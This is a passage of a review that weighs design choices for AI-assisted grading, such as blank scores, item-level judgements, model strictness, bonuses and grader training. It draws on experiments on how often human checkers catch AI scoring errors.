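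For a school that mainly wants graders to catch wrong scores, the extra missed errors still matter. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person judge whether the AI is right and another supply the correction. In marking, one teacher could flag doubtful scores for a colleague to re-mark. That removes the first teacher's reason to avoid corrections, but the colleague has to read the essay from the beginning. It might take less work to ask graders for a short reason whether they accept or change a score, which would even out the effort between the two choices. The experiment did not test that, and people might soon paste in the same reason every time.

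Whether participants caught an error depended on the type of error as well as on effort. They caught 82% of figures with wrong or swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as an emission. The same is probably true of essay marking, where a teacher can easily see that a model has added up the marks wrongly but will find it harder to see that it has misapplied a rubric term such as "well-developed support".

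The researchers also offered half the participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of the £1.95 everyone received, for finishing among the most accurate 10%. The offer had no consistent effect. The bonus may have been too small, or people may already have been trying as hard as they could. Paying graders more for accuracy is unlikely to help much if they can't tell which scores are wrong.

People's attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate overall. Beck and colleagues therefore suggest recruiting people with a range of attitudes. But they measured attitudes instead of assigning them, so something else about the sceptics may explain the result.

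The experiment also favoured sceptics, because Beck and colleagues calculated accuracy from the last seven figures, and the AI got four of those wrong. In the praise experiment, where the AI was right 80% of the time, the more trusting group did better. If a school chose only sceptics to check an accurate model, they could overturn more correct scores.

### Blank scores and item-by-item judgements

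FeedbackWriter, the tool in the Michigan trial, is designed to make corrections easy. An assistant who disagrees with its judgement on one of the about 35 rubric items can click a checkbox to reverse it, and the tool replaces its draft comment with one that fits the new judgement. Correcting an item therefore takes little more work than accepting it, which should reduce the temptation that Beck and colleagues found.

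The designers left the comment boxes and the final score blank to discourage over-reliance on the AI. The graders still drew on AI suggestions for 51% of their comments and on comments from earlier semesters for another 22%.

It is unclear how much the blank boxes helped, because Lu and colleagues did not compare them with boxes that the AI had already filled in. Each of the 35 items also started with the AI's answer, so the design removed the anchor from the total but not from the individual judgements.

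The trial's figures suggest that the assistants missed some errors. They reversed 11.3% of the AI's judgements, but the expert who checked 60 essays disagreed with 15.4% of the judgements GPT-4o made using the same procedure. Even if all the assistants' corrections were right, they would have missed more than a quarter of the errors, leaving about 4 in every 100 judgements wrong, or one or two items per essay. This estimate is rough, since the two percentages come from different sets of essays and the expert could also be wrong.

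Dividing a score into items also limits the effect of mistakes, since an error on one of 35 items usually changes the total only slightly. A single overall score can be off by several marks, and the grader can't see from it where the error lies. But itemized scoring needs a rubric that separates neatly into requirements. Lu and colleagues warn that their tool may suit argumentative or stylistic writing less well. Those are also the essays for which graders find a single overall mark hardest to check.

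Grading with AI took about as long as grading without it, but the trial did not separately measure how much time the blank boxes and the checkboxes added.

### Should the model be strict?

Lu and colleagues advise developers to err on the side of strictness. Several assistants said they preferred a model that sometimes wrongly marked a requirement as missing, because they could easily correct that. If the model wrongly marked a requirement as met, they might not look again, and one said, "I might skip over something."

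The reasoning is plausible. The assistant has to write a comment when the label is "missing", so she returns to the essay and may find the sentence that proves the model wrong. If the label is "met", she can move on without going back to the essay.

However, a stricter model helps only if it removes enough of the errors that graders would miss. Suppose graders catch 80% of false "missing" labels and 40% of false "met" labels. On average, each false "missing" label then leaves 0.2 errors, and each false "met" label leaves 0.6. Making the model stricter therefore reduces errors only if it adds fewer than three false "missing" labels for each false "met" label it removes. Graders also have to correct most of the added labels, which takes time.

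Nobody knows how often the assistants caught each type of error, because they could report only the mistakes they had noticed. If they missed most of the lenient errors, the model would have seemed stricter to them than it was. In one example of leniency from Lu and colleagues, the model often accepted an essay that called two goods "substitutes" when the instructors required "substitutes in consumption". The tool logged every reversal, so comparing those logs with an expert's judgements of the same essays would show the real catch rates.

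In the Greek experiment, teachers who thought an AI had given the scores corrected somewhat more of the error when the score was too harsh, leaving an average gap of 1.58 points, compared with 1.81 when it was too lenient. This is in line with the assistants' advice. Teachers also corrected harsh scores less when they thought the scores came from an AI rather than a colleague, but a developer deciding how strict to make a model needs to compare harsh AI scores with lenient AI scores.

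That comparison is also imperfect, because the harsh and lenient scores were attached to different exercises and teachers may have been reluctant to give a very low mark. The Greek results therefore don't confirm the case for strictness, but they contradict it less directly than they first seem to.

The two groups also faced different kinds of error. The Greek teachers saw an accurate checklist with a wrong total, while the Michigan assistants saw items that might be wrong and no total. If the Greek system had calculated the total from the checklist, four right answers at 2 points each would have given 8, and the harsh error could not have occurred. To test whether this explains the difference, researchers could give teachers the same three-point error either in the total or spread across the items. Until then, calculating totals from items the teacher has confirmed is a sensible precaution,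 because it takes almost no time and prevents the total from contradicting the checklist.

A strict model is also easier to justify for feedback on drafts than for final grades. In Michigan, the marks on first drafts did not count, and a student who received an unfair "missing" label could clarify the point in the next draft. Lu and colleagues say the model's strictness was particularly helpful at that stage. On a final exam, a student given the same unfair label would lose marks they had earned.

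### Training the grader or the assistant

Schools could also train graders to look for a model's typical mistakes, such as scoring strong essays too close to the middle of the scale. None of the experiments above compared graders trained in this way with untrained ones. The praise experiment offers some evidence that learning the task is not enough. Everyone in it first completed a training module on effective praise, and most of them still followed most of the wrong verdicts.

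Encountering errors early may not be enough either. In *Bias in the Loop*, the first three figures were all wrong for half the participants and all right for the other half, but this made no meaningful difference to how well they checked the next seven. Participants apparently had to spot the early errors themselves, so the study doesn't show whether people would learn more if someone pointed out the errors they missed.

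A school could try that with practice essays that have known reference scores. Marking 20 practice essays at 10 minutes each would take a teacher 3 hours and 20 minutes. In the earlier break-even example, a teacher who checks scores carefully saves 102 minutes per 100 essays, so they would need to mark about 200 essays to recover the practice time. The practice would probably be more useful to a department that uses the same model every year than to one running a short trial.

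In the "trained" AI condition in the registration for *Teacher Biases and AI*, the researchers prepare the assistant to be either fair or harsh. The teachers receive no special training, so the condition does not test whether training graders makes them rely less on wrong scores.

The experiment also randomly varies the student's name on identical work to test whether names influence marks and whether AI changes that influence. Results from the fair assistant could show whether preparing the tool better reduces grading errors. The trial was due to end in July 2026, and the registration contains no results.

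### The choices side by side

The table sets out the evidence for each choice and what it is likely to cost.

| Design choice | Evidence on wrong scores | Tested in grading? | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark first, then see the score | Favourable reports from the Jisc pilots, but Beijing novices still made many marks worse | Used in grading, but not compared with showing the score first | Full marking time, with possible savings only on comments |
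| Hide the score and flag large disagreements | Prevents anchoring of the first grader, but nobody re-marked the flagged sociology exams | Only the comparison of marks | Full marking time plus re-marking |
| Show written reasons | People followed about 6 more wrong verdicts per 100 and rejected about 3 fewer right ones | No, in judging tutors' praise | About 5 seconds per short reply |
| Highlight passages | No significant effect on following wrong verdicts | Not separately; tested in judging tutors' praise | About 5 seconds per short reply |
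| Require a corrected value | More missed errors, fewer false corrections and similar accuracy | No, in checking emissions data | Extra work for each correction |
| Pay a bonus for accuracy | No consistent effect | No, in checking emissions data | None, but it costs money |
| Leave the score blank and judge each item | Assistants reversed 11.3% of judgements but probably missed others | Only as part of a larger tool | No overall saving in the Michigan trial |
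| Make the model stricter | Assistants preferred it, but their catch rates are unknown | Only in interviews | More false "missing" labels to correct |
| Train graders to spot model errors | Not tested in these experiments | No | Several hours of practice at the start |
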